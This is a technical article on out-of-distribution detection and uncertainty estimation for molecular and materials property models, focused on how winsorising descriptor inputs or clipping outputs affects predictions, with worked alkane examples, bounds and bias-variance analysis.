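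| Property | Dropout | Evidential | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Shear modulus | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Formation energy | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Band gap | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Exfoliation energy | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Superconducting transition temperature | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

All the correlations with error are positive, but most are weak, and no method is best in every case. The size of the uncertainty is even less dependable than its ranking. On the hardest refractive-index tasks, two networks had similar average errors of 1.55 and 1.60, but their average uncertainties, expressed as variances, were 330,000 and 0.91.

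The worst failures were easier to spot, and even a crude check would catch them. On the superconductors, a network called SchNet had an average error of 69.5 million and an average variance of 2.7 × 10¹⁶, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 160 million.

### Gaussian-process variance

A Gaussian process gives a variance with every prediction. For a new input x it is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k,

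where k lists the kernel similarities between x and each training molecule, K holds the similarities among the training molecules, σₙ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The measured property does not appear in the formula. It affects the variance only through the kernel's settings, such as the length scale, which training normally chooses to suit the data. Once these are fixed, the variance measures how well the training inputs surround x. Two molecules with equally good coverage get the same variance, even if the property changes smoothly around one and jumps around the other.

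With the usual stationary kernel, the variance also cannot exceed its prior level. With one noise-free training molecule, it reaches 63% of that level at a distance of one length scale and 98% at two. If the software has standardised the property, the prior standard deviation is typically about 1. In the earlier example where the property keeps rising, the prediction at z = 24.8 is 0 and the true value is 7.4, so the predicted uncertainty is high enough to serve as a warning but greatly understates the possible error.

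### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction methods compress a feature vector into fewer numbers, expand it again and measure what has been lost. In principal component analysis, the reconstruction of a standardised vector z is VVᵀz, where the columns of V are the components that the analyst keeps, and the reconstruction error is

e = |z − VVᵀz|².

Suppose the analyst keeps only the component for the sum of the two features with a correlation of 0.95. The molecule at (2, −2) is reconstructed as (0, 0), so its squared reconstruction error is 8, and the method correctly marks it as unusual. A molecule at (20, 20) has an error of 0, so the method misses it, although it is 20 standard deviations from the mean on both features.

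In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove the general result that any point on the line or plane spanned by the kept components has zero reconstruction error, however far it is from the training data. The same holds for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore its inputs. For ReLU autoencoders, they construct a simple data set on which this failure is certain. Their experiments with tables and images show that nonlinear autoencoders can also fail this way in practice.

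Reconstruction error can miss very large molecules when descriptors grow with molecular size, since size is often one of the main directions of variation. The 30-carbon chain is still easy to detect from its carbon count and Wiener index, because their z-scores of 6.3 and 24.8 are so unequal. If the analyst keeps only the sum of these z-scores, the chain's squared reconstruction error is 171. But if all the descriptors grew in proportion to size, even a giant molecule would have a small error.

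A network can instead reconstruct the molecule itself. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) trains one model both to predict a molecule's biological activity and to reconstruct the molecule, and derives a score called unfamiliarity from the reconstruction. On more than 30 bioactivity data sets, unfamiliarity identified out-of-distribution molecules and reliably predicted how well the activity classifier would perform. It also remained informative on large molecular libraries with strong distribution shifts. The proof by Bouman and Heskes concerns vectors of numbers, so it does not directly apply to reconstructing molecules.

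The researchers then used unfamiliarity to select molecules for laboratory tests against two kinases, enzymes that are common drug targets. Few studies of out-of-distribution detection include such tests. They found seven compounds that were active at low micromolar concentrations and had limited similarity to the training molecules. This shows that the screen can find active molecules unlike those in the training set, but measuring how much the unfamiliarity score contributed would require comparing success rates at high and low unfamiliarity.

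### Conformal prediction intervals

Conformal prediction turns any model's predictions into intervals with a guaranteed hit rate. In the simplest version, the user sets aside n calibration molecules that play no part in training and calculates the absolute error on each. For 90% intervals, let q be the k-th smallest of these errors, where k is 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. The interval for a new molecule is

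ŷ(x) − q to ŷ(x) + q.

With 99 calibration molecules, q is the 90th smallest error. If the new molecule is exchangeable with them, meaning that all orderings of the 100 molecules are equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The probability that its error is at most q is therefore at least 90%. This holds for any model and any error distribution.

Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, and a molecule from a new chemical series breaks that condition. Suppose the interval's half-width, q, is 0.5 in the example where the property levels off. At z = 24.8 a ReLU network predicts 7.4, so the interval runs from 6.9 to 7.9. This is as narrow as the interval for an ordinary molecule, but the true value is 0.6.

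A common refinement of conformal prediction divides each calibration error by an uncertainty score u, such as ensemble disagreement, and uses the interval ŷ ± q·u(x), where q is a quantile of the scaled errors. The intervals widen as u rises, but a random forest's u levels off outside the range of the training data, so the interval width does too. Weighting each calibration molecule by the ratio of the new input density to the old one can correct for covariate shift, but not where the old density is zero, because there are no calibration molecules there to weight.

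Even with exchangeable data, the 90% coverage is an average over all molecules, so the intervals can achieve it while failing on the unusual molecules, which are of most concern. If 5% of molecules are unusual and the intervals miss every one, 94.7% coverage on the rest still gives 90% overall.

### Density and distance scores in materials science

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested kernel density against the errors of four kinds of model on four materials data sets and one artificial one. Their score is

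d = 1 − p(x)/p_max,

where p is the estimated density of the training data and p_max is its highest value at any training point. The score is 0 in the densest region and 1 where the estimated density is zero. They counted a prediction as reliable if its error was smaller than the average error from always predicting the mean.

They grouped predictions by d and calculated an RMSE for each group. In 16 of 20 combinations of data set and model, a cut-off on d perfectly separated the reliable groups from the unreliable ones. They acknowledge that this is partly because they chose the cut-offs to fit those groups.

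Individual predictions were harder to judge. For random forests on the diffusion data, 96% of the accepted predictions were reliable, compared with 57% of all predictions. But in 7 of the 20 combinations, the chosen cut-off did no better than accepting every prediction. For the random forest on superconductors, for instance, 62% of predictions were reliable both before and after the check. Schultz and colleagues chose cut-offs by F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are reliable with the share of reliable predictions that are accepted, so the cut-off with the highest score can be one that rejects nothing. A stricter cut-off could still help, because d did carry some information about which predictions were reliable when assessed across all possible cut-offs.

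Ensemble uncertainties generally became less accurate as d rose, even after Schultz and colleagues had calibrated them on left-out data. A density check can therefore flag unreliable uncertainties. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) uses d in this way for models of 33 properties, with one cut-off for prediction error and another for the quality of the uncertainty. Schultz and colleagues caution that the density estimate can fail when there are very many features. Their diffusion models used 25 features, far fewer than a full Mordred vector contains.

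Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) got much worse results with graph networks in *MOOD*. They tested whether 15 detectors could tell held-back materials from ordinary ones using the networks' internal representations. The tests covered 264 combinations of property, network and held-back group, such as carbides or cubic crystals. The detectors' average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.496 to 0.531, close to guessing.

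This is partly because materials in a held-back group are not always harder to predict. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error on the held-back group was no higher than on ordinary materials, so failing to detect the group did not reduce accuracy. In the other 153, the best detector's ROC-AUC rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the ratio of held-back error to ordinary error, though with considerable scatter.

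Yu and colleagues also tested whether the scores predict error, by discarding the materials to which each detector gave the highest anomaly scores. On a scale where discarding materials at random scores 0 and discarding those with the largest true errors scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. The scores are therefore useful, but they fail to flag most unreliable predictions.

Detection often failed because of the representation. For three of the five properties, even a classifier trained on the correct labels could not separate the groups, although in some cases their compositions differed substantially. The networks had apparently discarded the relevant information because it was not needed to predict the property. A descriptor model has an advantage because a detector can use the original descriptors.

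Distance measured inside a neural network can predict the model's error. *A quantitative uncertainty metric controls error in neural network-driven chemical discovery* (2019) measured the distance to the training data in the network's internal representation, and found that a tighter cut-off on this distance systematically lowered the error on the molecules that remained.

### Is the limit inherent?

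Many QSAR researchers think that models inevitably lose accuracy away from their training data. Von Korff and Sander (2022), in *Limits of Prediction for Machine Learning in Drug Discovery*, call it well known that statistical models lose their predictive power outside the range of calibration. Variational AI, which develops its own activity-prediction model, disputes that this loss is inevitable in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. It argues that image classifiers generalise far from their training examples, and that molecular models should be able to do the same with better algorithms and more data.

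The company's results suggest that the QSAR premise holds on average. It tested several models on the potency of compounds against 37 kinases. Close to the training set, the mean squared error was about 0.25, a typical error of a factor of 3 in potency, and it rose steadily with Tanimoto distance (1 minus the Tanimoto similarity). According to the company, a mean squared error of 2.0, or a factor of 26, is still small enough to tell a potent compound from an inactive one. The trend was similar for nearest neighbours, random forests and the company's deep-learning model, and it held for other measures of distance, including Gaussian-process variance.

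Distance from the training data does not always predict error, though. Von Korff and Sander generated sets of about 300 similar molecules by randomly removing atoms from three drugs, and trained models to predict properties calculated from the structures. With the molecules in random order, the better models predicted molecular weight with an error of 1–3%. Errors were much larger when the test molecules all had higher or all had lower values than the training molecules, so similarity to known compounds did not ensure accuracy. Linear methods performed best, so a model of the right form can also remain useful beyond the range of its training values.

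The argument from images is weaker. Variational AI found that an image classifier's accuracy did not depend on the pixel distance from a test image to the nearest training image. It also found that two photographs of Persian cats are no closer by this measure than photographs of a cat and an electric fan. Pixel distance mostly reflects the pattern of light and dark, so its failure to predict error shows that it is a poor measure of similarity, not that the classifier is extrapolating. Bonnasse-Gahot found that accuracy did track closeness to training images when he measured closeness in a network's compressed internal representation.

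The test photographs also came from the same collection as the training photographs, which had about 1,000 examples of each class. Testing on drawings instead of photographs would be a closer parallel to testing on a new chemical series. Kang and colleagues found that predictions drifted towards a constant under that kind of shift. Image models therefore have limits too, but pixel distance does not show where those limits are.

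Variational AI has better evidence from a classifier pretrained on a large labelled collection, which can learn a new class of image with 63.6% accuracy from one example and 84.6% from ten. Broad training clearly reduces how many examples a model needs of each new class. A larger training set has a similar effect on molecular models. When Panapitiya and Saldanha defined domains for models trained on 1,117 and on 20,229 molecules, the larger set's domains covered more of a random sample of 10,000 compounds. When the domains covered the same number of these compounds, the model trained on the larger set was also generally more accurate.

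The company is therefore right that the size of an applicability domain is not a fixed property of chemistry. This matters because most drug-like compounds lie beyond a Tanimoto distance of 0.6 from any compound tested against a given common kinase, so a strict domain would exclude them. But more data helps mainly by bringing new molecules closer to known ones. Where there is no data, predictions still depend on an assumption about how the property continues, and a better algorithm can only make that assumption more plausible.

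## What winsorising does to a feature and to a prediction

Winsorising limits each descriptor at a cap, so a molecule far past the cap gets the same prediction as one exactly at it. This builds into the model the simplest assumption about how a property continues beyond the data, which is that it stops changing.

Winsorising is named after Charles P. Winsor, an engineer who became a biostatistician, and the term originally referred to a way of summarising a sample. Suppose ten measurements of the same quantity are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 97. Their mean is 14, although nine of them are 8 or less. To winsorise the lowest and highest tenth, a statistician replaces the 2 with the next-lowest value, 3, and the 97 with the next-highest, 8. The mean falls to 5.2. Trimming would discard the 2 and the 97 instead, leaving eight numbers with a mean of 5.1. Winsorising keeps all ten entries, which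 matters for a model that has to return a prediction for every molecule and so cannot drop those with extreme values.

Classical winsorising takes its limits from the sample itself. The winsorising function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates percentiles of whatever numbers the user passes in. That suits a finished sample but not new inputs to a model, because the prediction for a molecule would depend on which other molecules were in the same batch. If a user passed in the Wiener index of a single 30-carbon chain, the function would leave it unchanged. If the batch also included nineteen short chains and the user winsorised 5% at each end, the function would reduce the 30-carbon chain's index to that of the longest short chain.

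A predictive model therefore needs caps that come from the training data and stay fixed. Feature-engine's *Winsorizer*, a Python tool for preparing tables, calculates and stores the caps in its fitting step, then applies them to any later data in its transforming step. In the documentation's Titanic example, the caps from the training passengers are 67.7 for age and 174.7 for fare, and the tool applies the same caps to the test passengers.

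Some programs clip the model's output instead, which limits the prediction but leaves the features unchanged. A model can use both kinds of clipping, which fail in different ways.

### The algorithm

Winsorising for prediction takes four steps:

1. For each feature j, choose a lower cap aⱼ and an upper cap bⱼ from the training data, and store them with the model.
2. For a new molecule, calculate each value xⱼ and replace it with x′ⱼ = min(max(xⱼ, aⱼ), bⱼ).
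3. Predict from the capped vector x′.
4. Return the prediction together with a list of the features that changed and how far each lay beyond its cap.

With caps at −3 and 3, for example, a z of 24.8 becomes 3, a z of −5 becomes −3 and a z of 1.2 stays as it is.

If test molecules also influenced the caps, an extreme test molecule would widen them. The test would then no longer show how the model treats a molecule outside its training data.

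The record in the last step matters because the capped vector looks ordinary and nobody can recover the original values from it. The record is easy to leave out, since the prediction does not need it. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler*, which rescales features to a fixed range and can clip new values to it, reversing the scaling may not restore clipped data. The documentation also states that clipping does not prevent a shift between training and test data and can distort the test distribution. Any range check or distance measure should therefore use the original values.

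As with the training box, how far features fall beyond the limit is more useful than how many do. If fastprop's 1,613 descriptors were normally distributed, an ordinary molecule would have about four beyond ±3 standard deviations by chance.

### Rules for the caps

Clipping in scikit-learn's scaler uses the training minimum and maximum. Feature-engine offers four other rules, based on the standard deviation, the interquartile range (IQR, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), the median absolute deviation (MAD, the median distance from the median) and percentiles. The table shows all five rules applied to two training sets from earlier examples, the eleven chains of 5 to 15 carbons and the 1,000 molecules, one of which contains a single boron atom.

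| Upper cap | Carbon count | Wiener index | Boron count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maximum | 15 | 560 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 14.5 | 508 | 0 |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 19.5 | 733 | 0.096 |
| 75th percentile + 1.5 IQR | 20 | 708 | 0 |
| Median + 3.29 MAD | 19.9 | 563 | 0 |

Capping features at their training minimum and maximum leaves every training value unchanged. For the alkanes, carbon count, Wiener index and average mass per atom all rise with chain length, so capping them at their maxima gives any chain longer than 15 carbons the same feature vector as the 15-carbon chain. The model therefore predicts the same property value for both.

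Winsorising at three standard deviations from the mean changes the 30-carbon chain's inputs to 19.5 carbons and a Wiener index of about 733. Both values exceed the training maxima of 15 and 560, so the model still extrapolates, but the Wiener index is now 1 standard deviation above its training maximum instead of 23. The matching lower cap on the Wiener index is −303, which has no effect because no molecule can have a negative index.

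The same rule caps the boron count at 0.096, which is below the count of the one training molecule that contains boron, so molecules with one boron atom and with five both end up at 0.096. The percentile, IQR and MAD rules set the cap to 0, which erases boron from the data. Percentile caps also change many ordinary values. Caps at the 5th and 95th percentiles would change up to a tenth of an ordinary molecule's features, or about 160 of 1,613.

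Rules based on extremes or standard deviations work poorly when the training data already contain an outlier. If a 60-carbon chain is added to the eleven training chains, the training maximum of the Wiener index rises from 560 to 35,990, and the cap at three standard deviations rises from 733 to about 32,900. A new 30-carbon chain, with an index of 4,495, then falls below both caps and is left unchanged, although the training set has nothing between 560 and 35,990. The IQR cap rises only from 708 to about 850, so it would still limit the new chain's value. A rule that resists outliers is therefore preferable for descriptors with long tails, while the training range is preferable for counts that are nearly always 0.

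Caps can also be deliberately loose. *Learning from Shader Program Traces* (2021), a computer-graphics study, feeds the intermediate values of a program into a neural network. It takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of each value, widens the interval between them by twice its length on both sides, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. It then caps the rescaled values at −2 and 2 to leave room for extrapolation. For the Wiener index of the eleven chains, the upper cap would be about 2,670, or 14 standard deviations above the mean. The study does not cap values with ten or fewer distinct levels. In chemistry, that exemption would cover most counts of rare atoms, including the boron count that reached a z of 158.

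A hard cap has a kink, and it treats all values beyond it alike. A smooth function can approach the limit gradually. RealMLP, a neural network for tables that Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart (2024), in *Better by Default*, introduced, uses

f(x) = x / √(1 + (x/3)²),

which is close to x for small values and approaches 3 or −3 for large ones.

| Scaled value | Hard cap at 3 | Smooth version |
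|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.68 |
| 24.8 | 3 | 2.98 |
| 158 | 3 | 3.00 |

The smooth version preserves the order of all values, so in principle the model can still distinguish a chain of 30 carbons from one of 60. But the difference is only about 0.02, too small to matter unless the model is extremely sensitive to that feature. The drawback is that the smooth version also compresses ordinary values, so an increase from 2 to 3 shrinks to less than half its size.

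### Capping in training or only at prediction

Caps set at the training minimum and maximum change no training values, so applying them during training makes no difference to the fitted model. Tighter caps change some of those values and therefore affect the fit if they are applied during training.

Suppose that one boron atom raises a property by 2 units. A linear model trained on uncapped data fits this increase to the change from z = −0.03 (no boron) to z = 31.6 (one atom). If the user then caps inputs at 3 only at prediction, the cap reduces one boron atom to the equivalent of 0.096 atoms, so the model adds 0.19 units instead of 2. This error occurs even for the training molecule that contains boron.

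If the cap also applies in training, the only values in the training data are z = −0.03 and z = 3, and the model learns that the difference between them corresponds to 2 units. Its prediction for a molecule with one boron atom is then correct, but a molecule with five also gets 2 units because the cap gives both molecules z = 3.

Capping the training data also makes a network's training more stable. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a single value of 31.6 can move the weight about ten times as far as a value of 3. *HydroGEM* (2025), a model that checks the quality of river-flow data, therefore clips its inputs at ±3 during training. It reads 576-hour sequences, in which even rare extremes can cause gradient explosion, where weight updates become so large that training breaks down. A limit of ±3 leaves about 99.7% of normally distributed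 values unchanged. *HydroGEM* does not clip its outputs, so it can still reproduce the full range of river flows.

Capping features in training but not at prediction gives the worst result. The network would receive a z of 24.8 after training on inputs no larger than 3, and its predictions would become extreme, just as they do without winsorising.

### fastprop, RealMLP and CheMeleon

Burns and Green state that fastprop, like other machine-learning methods, is not intended for inputs outside its training feature space. They add that descriptors may worsen the problem because they can go out of distribution, and they offer winsorising as an optional remedy. The option, which is off by default, limits the standardised descriptors to ±3. The fastprop documentation lists it among the training settings, so the network learns from capped inputs. Burns and Green turn it on in their example configuration,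 which uses 55 polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (flat molecules of fused carbon rings), from two-ring naphthalene to the far larger circumcoronene. A random split of a set this small and varied can easily leave the largest molecule out of training.

RealMLP always applies its smooth function, both in training and at prediction, after subtracting each feature's median and dividing by its IQR. Holzmüller and colleagues explain that this scaling stops outliers from distorting the scale of ordinary values, while the smooth function stops them from affecting the result too strongly. In the example with the extra 60-carbon chain, dividing by the standard deviation would squeeze the Wiener indices of the other eleven chains into an interval 0.05 wide, and the network could barely distinguish them. Dividing by the IQR spreads them over an interval 1.7 wide.

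When a feature has an IQR of 0, as the boron count does, RealMLP doubles the value and divides it by the training range instead of the IQR. A count of one becomes 2, which the smooth function reduces to 1.66, and a count of five becomes 10, which it reduces to 2.87. Of the rules described here, only this one both limits the boron count and keeps one atom distinct from five.

Burns and colleagues also winsorised Mordred descriptors, but as training targets rather than inputs. They trained a network, CheMeleon, to predict the descriptors of a million molecules, then fine-tuned it on other properties. They limited the descriptors to six standard deviations, probably because of the squared-error loss. In a set of a million molecules, a descriptor that is 1 for a single molecule and 0 for the rest has a z of 1,000 for that molecule, and a predicted z of 0 would give a squared error of a million.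 The cap reduces this to 36. It cannot limit the fine-tuned model's predictions for an unusual molecule, because CheMeleon's input is an uncapped graph of atoms and bonds, and Burns and colleagues discard the layers that predict the descriptors before fine-tuning.

Some common preprocessing steps winsorise features under another name. A quantile transform replaces each value with its rank among the training values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and normally assigns 1 to everything above the training maximum. TabPFN, a neural network trained on synthetic tables, uses transforms of this type. *Add quantile_uni_extrapolate preprocessor preset* (LeoGrin, 2026) proposes changing TabPFN's code to extend the scale linearly beyond 0 and 1, to preserve information about out-of-distribution inputs. Newer versions of TabPFN trained with this setting need the change to load. Spline features, which replace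 a number with the values of several smooth curves, can also cap a feature. In scikit-learn, these curves stay constant outside the training range by default, but the user can choose an error message or a linear continuation instead.

### A bound on every prediction

The vectors that satisfy all the caps form a box, B, which includes its own edges. A continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a smallest and a largest value there. For a continuous model g, there are therefore two numbers L and U with

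L ≤ g(x′) ≤ U for every x′ in B.

Winsorising moves every input into B, so no molecule can produce a prediction below L or above U. This bound holds for continuous models, including linear regression and networks with ReLU, GELU or sigmoid units. It also holds for the smooth function, whose values stay between −3 and 3. The only other requirement is that every feature has a value, since a missing value cannot be compared with a cap.

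The bound can be very wide. For a linear model with caps at ±3, the prediction lies within

3(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_p|)

of the constant b. With one feature and a weight of 0.3, this is 0.9 units. With 1,613 features and weights of average size 0.01, it is 48 units, which would be 48 standard deviations of a standardised property. For a network, suppose the prediction changes by at most K units for each unit of distance in standardised feature space. The corners of the box are 3√p from the centre, or about 120 for 1,613 features, so a prediction can differ by up to 120K from the one for an average molecule. The guarantee excludes predictions of arbitrary size, but it still allows very bad ones.

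For a particular molecule, the improvement can be much greater than the bound suggests. Two linear models of the eleven chains, one with weights of 1 and 0 on carbon count and Wiener index and the other with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, nearly agree on the training data but predict 6.3 and −2.9 for the 30-carbon chain. Capping at ±3 gives both features a z of 3, so both models predict 3. The standard error of a fitted model's prediction falls from 22 times the measurement noise to about the same size as the noise. This is because when both features are capped at the same z, the prediction depends only on the sum of the weights, which the training data determine well.

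Clipping the output bounds predictions more tightly, because it can confine them to the range of the training targets. For regression, RealMLP clips its outputs as well as its inputs, and Holzmüller and colleagues observed that output clipping helps mainly when the model's settings are poorly chosen. The neural network in AutoGluon, a program that trains and combines models automatically, clips both its training targets and its predictions by default.

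Output clipping acts after the model has made a bad prediction. In the alkane example, the property ranges from −1.6 to 1.6 over the training chains, and its true value for the 30-carbon chain is 6.3. Output clipping would raise the model's prediction from −2.9 to −1.6, the training minimum, even though the true value is above the training maximum. If the user capped the inputs at their training maxima instead, the same model would predict 1.4, which is still well below the true value but near the correct end of the training range.

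### The error that remains

Let t(x) be the true property of a molecule with feature vector x, and x′ the capped vector. Adding and subtracting t(x′) splits the error of the capped prediction into two parts:

g(x′) − t(x) = [g(x′) − t(x′)] + [t(x′) − t(x)].

By the triangle inequality,

|g(x′) − t(x)| ≤ |g(x′) − t(x′)| + |t(x′) − t(x)|.

The error is therefore at most the model's error at the capped point plus the change in the true value between the capped and original points. It can be smaller, because the two parts may have opposite signs.

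In predicting molecular weight, a perfect model's error comes entirely from the difference in true weight between the original molecule and the capped input. With caps at the training minimum and maximum, a perfect model of the eleven chains predicts 212 daltons for a 30-carbon chain, which is the weight of the 15-carbon chain. The true weight is 423 daltons, so the error is about 210 daltons. It rises to about 630 daltons for a 60-carbon chain and grows without limit as the chain lengthens. For a property that is a fraction between 0 and 1, the difference in true values can never exceed 1.

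Wider caps move the capped point closer to the real one, which usually reduces the difference between the true property values at the two points. They also move the capped point farther from the training data, where the model's error is usually larger. Testing on molecules from the same source as the training data gives some idea of the model's error near the edge of that data, but not of how the property changes beyond it. The choice of cap therefore depends partly on knowledge of the property that the training set does not contain.

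The formula also requires the property to have a true value at the capped point. It has one at 15 carbons, because that chain is a real molecule. With caps at ±3, the capped point is at 19.5 carbons, which no molecule has, so t(x′) makes sense only if the property follows a smooth trend that can be interpolated between whole numbers of carbons. Nobody can measure the model's error there directly.

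### Why decision trees do not change

Capping at the training minimum and maximum never changes the prediction of an ordinary decision tree. Every test in such a tree asks whether one feature xⱼ is at most some threshold c. The threshold separates training molecules from one another, so at least one of them has a value of c or less and at least one has a value above c. Hence

minⱼ ≤ c < maxⱼ.

A new value can fall in three places:

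- If xⱼ lies within the training range, capping leaves it unchanged, so the answer to the test is the same.
- If xⱼ is above maxⱼ, capping replaces it with maxⱼ. Both numbers are greater than c, so the answer is no before and after.
- If xⱼ is below minⱼ, capping replaces it with minⱼ. Both numbers are at most c, so the answer is yes before and after.

Every test has the same result, so the molecule reaches the same leaf. This is also true of random forests and boosted trees, which combine such trees.

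The proof holds only if the caps are at or beyond the training extremes. A tree that separates boron compounds from the rest would place its threshold between 0 and 1, typically at 0.5. If a user capped the boron count at 0.096 during prediction but not training, every boron compound would follow the branch for compounds without boron. The proof also does not cover trees that test weighted sums of several features or fit a formula in each leaf, because capping one feature can change the sum or the formula's output.

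A network with the same caps is flat in the same places as a tree. Once a feature is beyond its cap, increasing it further doesn't change the prediction, but the network can still respond to the molecule's other features while they are within their caps. The flat part may be at a different level, because a tree predicts the average of its outermost leaf and the network uses its own prediction at the cap.

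In the earlier example, the property rises by 0.3 units per standard deviation up to the edge of the data at z = 2. Capping the feature at the training maximum lowers the ReLU network's prediction at z = 24.8 from about 7.4 to 0.6, the same as the tree's. With a cap at z = 3, the network continues the trend for one more standard deviation and predicts 0.9. This is off by 0.3 if the property levels off at the edge and by 6.5 if it keeps rising.

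## What winsorising costs

Capping a feature limits the error that a badly estimated slope can cause in a prediction, but the model then ignores any real change in the property beyond the cap. In a linear model with one feature, both errors have simple formulas, and comparing them shows when capping is worthwhile.

### Bias and variance in a linear model

Suppose the true property is a + bz, where z is a standardised feature, and each of n training measurements has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Let S be the sum of the squared z-values over the training molecules. For a new molecule at z, the uncapped prediction is correct on average, so its expected squared error is simply the variance given earlier for linear regression, here written with S:

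σ²(1/n + z²/S).

A cap at c, below z, reduces the variance, but the prediction misses the change in the property between c and z, which is b(z − c). The expected squared error becomes

σ²(1/n + c²/S) + b²(z − c)².

Capping wins when the squared bias it adds is smaller than the variance it removes:

b²(z − c)² < σ²(z² − c²)/S.

Since z² − c² = (z − c)(z + c), dividing both sides by (z − c)² gives

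b² < σ²(z + c) / (S(z − c)).

For example, suppose a model has 20 training molecules, so S = 20, and σ = 0.5. For a new molecule at z = 6 and a cap at 3, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 9/(20 × 3) = 0.0375, so capping lowers the expected squared error only if the slope is smaller than about 0.19 in magnitude.

As z increases, (z + c)/(z − c) approaches 1 and the critical slope approaches σ/√S, the standard error of the estimated slope (0.11 here). For a very distant molecule on a truly linear trend, capping therefore reduces the expected squared error only if the slope is so small that it would be hard to distinguish from zero using the training data. Just past the cap, capping helps with much steeper slopes, but it changes the error little. At z = 3.3 the critical slope is 0.51, and with a slope of 0.3 the cap lowers the expected squared error only from 0.149 to 0.133. With more training data,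 capping helps on a linear trend only for smaller slopes. With 1,000 training molecules, the critical slope at z = 6 falls from 0.19 to 0.027.

All of this assumes that the trend continues. The table gives the expected squared errors at z = 6 for a slope of 0.3, both if the trend continues and if the property levels off at the cap.

| True property beyond z = 3 | Without capping | With capping |
|---|---|---|
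| Keeps rising at the same rate | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Levels off | 1.27 | 0.13 |

The two possible true values differ by 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units. This difference adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the squared error of the capped prediction if the trend continues, or to that of the uncapped prediction if the trend stops.

If none of the 20 training molecules lies beyond the cap, the user cannot tell from the data which row applies, so the choice depends on what they believe about the property there. If they consider only these two possibilities, capping is the better choice when the chance that the trend continues is below about 71%. If the property is certain to keep rising, but more slowly, capping is better when the slope beyond the cap is less than about 71% of the slope before it. With unlimited data, both thresholds fall to 50% because only the bias remains. Chemical knowledge sometimes decides the question.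 For example, molecular weight has to keep rising with the carbon count, and the fraction of a drug that the gut absorbs cannot exceed 1.

Clipping the output can be safer in this respect. *When Error Mitigation Makes Things Worse* (2026) proves that if the true value is known to lie in some interval, moving a prediction from outside the interval to its nearest end never increases the error. Capping an input has no such guarantee, as the rise from 0.46 to 0.94 shows. The guarantee for outputs requires an interval that is certain to contain the true value, and the range of the training targets may not contain it. A clipped prediction can also still be poor. In the paper's example, the true value is 0, a raw estimate is 0.1 and an extrapolated estimate is 3. Clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 reduces the extrapolated estimate to 1, which is still ten times as far from the true value as the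 raw estimate.

Capping helps more when features are redundant, because redundancy increases the variance that capping removes. In the alkane model that uses both carbon count and Wiener index, with measurement noise of 0.4 units, capping at 3 reduces the standard error for the 30-carbon chain from 8.8 to about 0.4 units and adds a bias of 6.3 − 3 = 3.3. The drop in standard error clearly outweighs the bias, even though the true relationship is linear. However, a model with carbon count alone has a standard error of 0.8 units without a cap, so removing the redundant descriptor would work even better.

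The scale of the prediction also matters. Many ecological models predict the logarithm of an animal's abundance. If the true abundance is 10, a prediction that is 0.9 too high on the natural-log scale gives 24.6 animals, while one that is 0.9 too low gives 4.1. An overprediction therefore produces a larger error in the number of animals than an underprediction of the same size on the log scale. *Spatial Projection and Clamping*, Peterman's guide to software that maps where species live, accordingly calls clamping especially important for such models. However, *The Big Caveat*, guidance from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, warns that clamping may underpredict the full extent of the conditions that suit a species.

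### Extreme values that are correct

Winsorising makes most sense when an extreme value is probably a mistake. *HydroGEM* caps its river-flow inputs to limit the influence of measurement spikes, brief sensor failures and transmission errors. In those cases, the capped value may well be closer to the true value than the recorded one. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cautions that winsorising limits the effect of extreme values without addressing their cause. If the extreme values are genuine, as with the incomes of the richest households, capping them changes the population that the data describe.

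Molecular descriptor values are nearly always genuine. Unless someone entered the wrong structure, a Wiener index of 4,495 is exact. Capping it replaces a correct number with a false one in the hope of a better prediction.

The lost information matters most in a search for extreme properties. Segal and Netanyahu (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns* that discovering high-performance materials and molecules requires finding property values outside the known distribution. The best candidates will often have extreme descriptors too, and capping makes them look alike.

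It can even reverse their order. Suppose a model of the alkanes has weights of 1 on carbon count and −0.2 on average mass per atom, with both features capped at ±3. Average mass per atom stays within its caps for all three chains in the table.

| Carbons in chain | z, carbon count | z, average mass per atom | Uncapped prediction | Capped prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 2.68 |
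| 30 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 2.58 |
| 60 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 15.3 | 2.50 |

Without caps, the model ranks the longest chain first by a wide margin. With caps, carbon count is 3 for all three chains, so the minor feature determines the order and the longest chain comes last. A chemist who could make only one of these molecules would choose the 20-carbon chain.

A yes-or-no decision is less sensitive to capping. If the question is only whether the property exceeds 2, the capped and uncapped predictions lead to the same answer for every chain.

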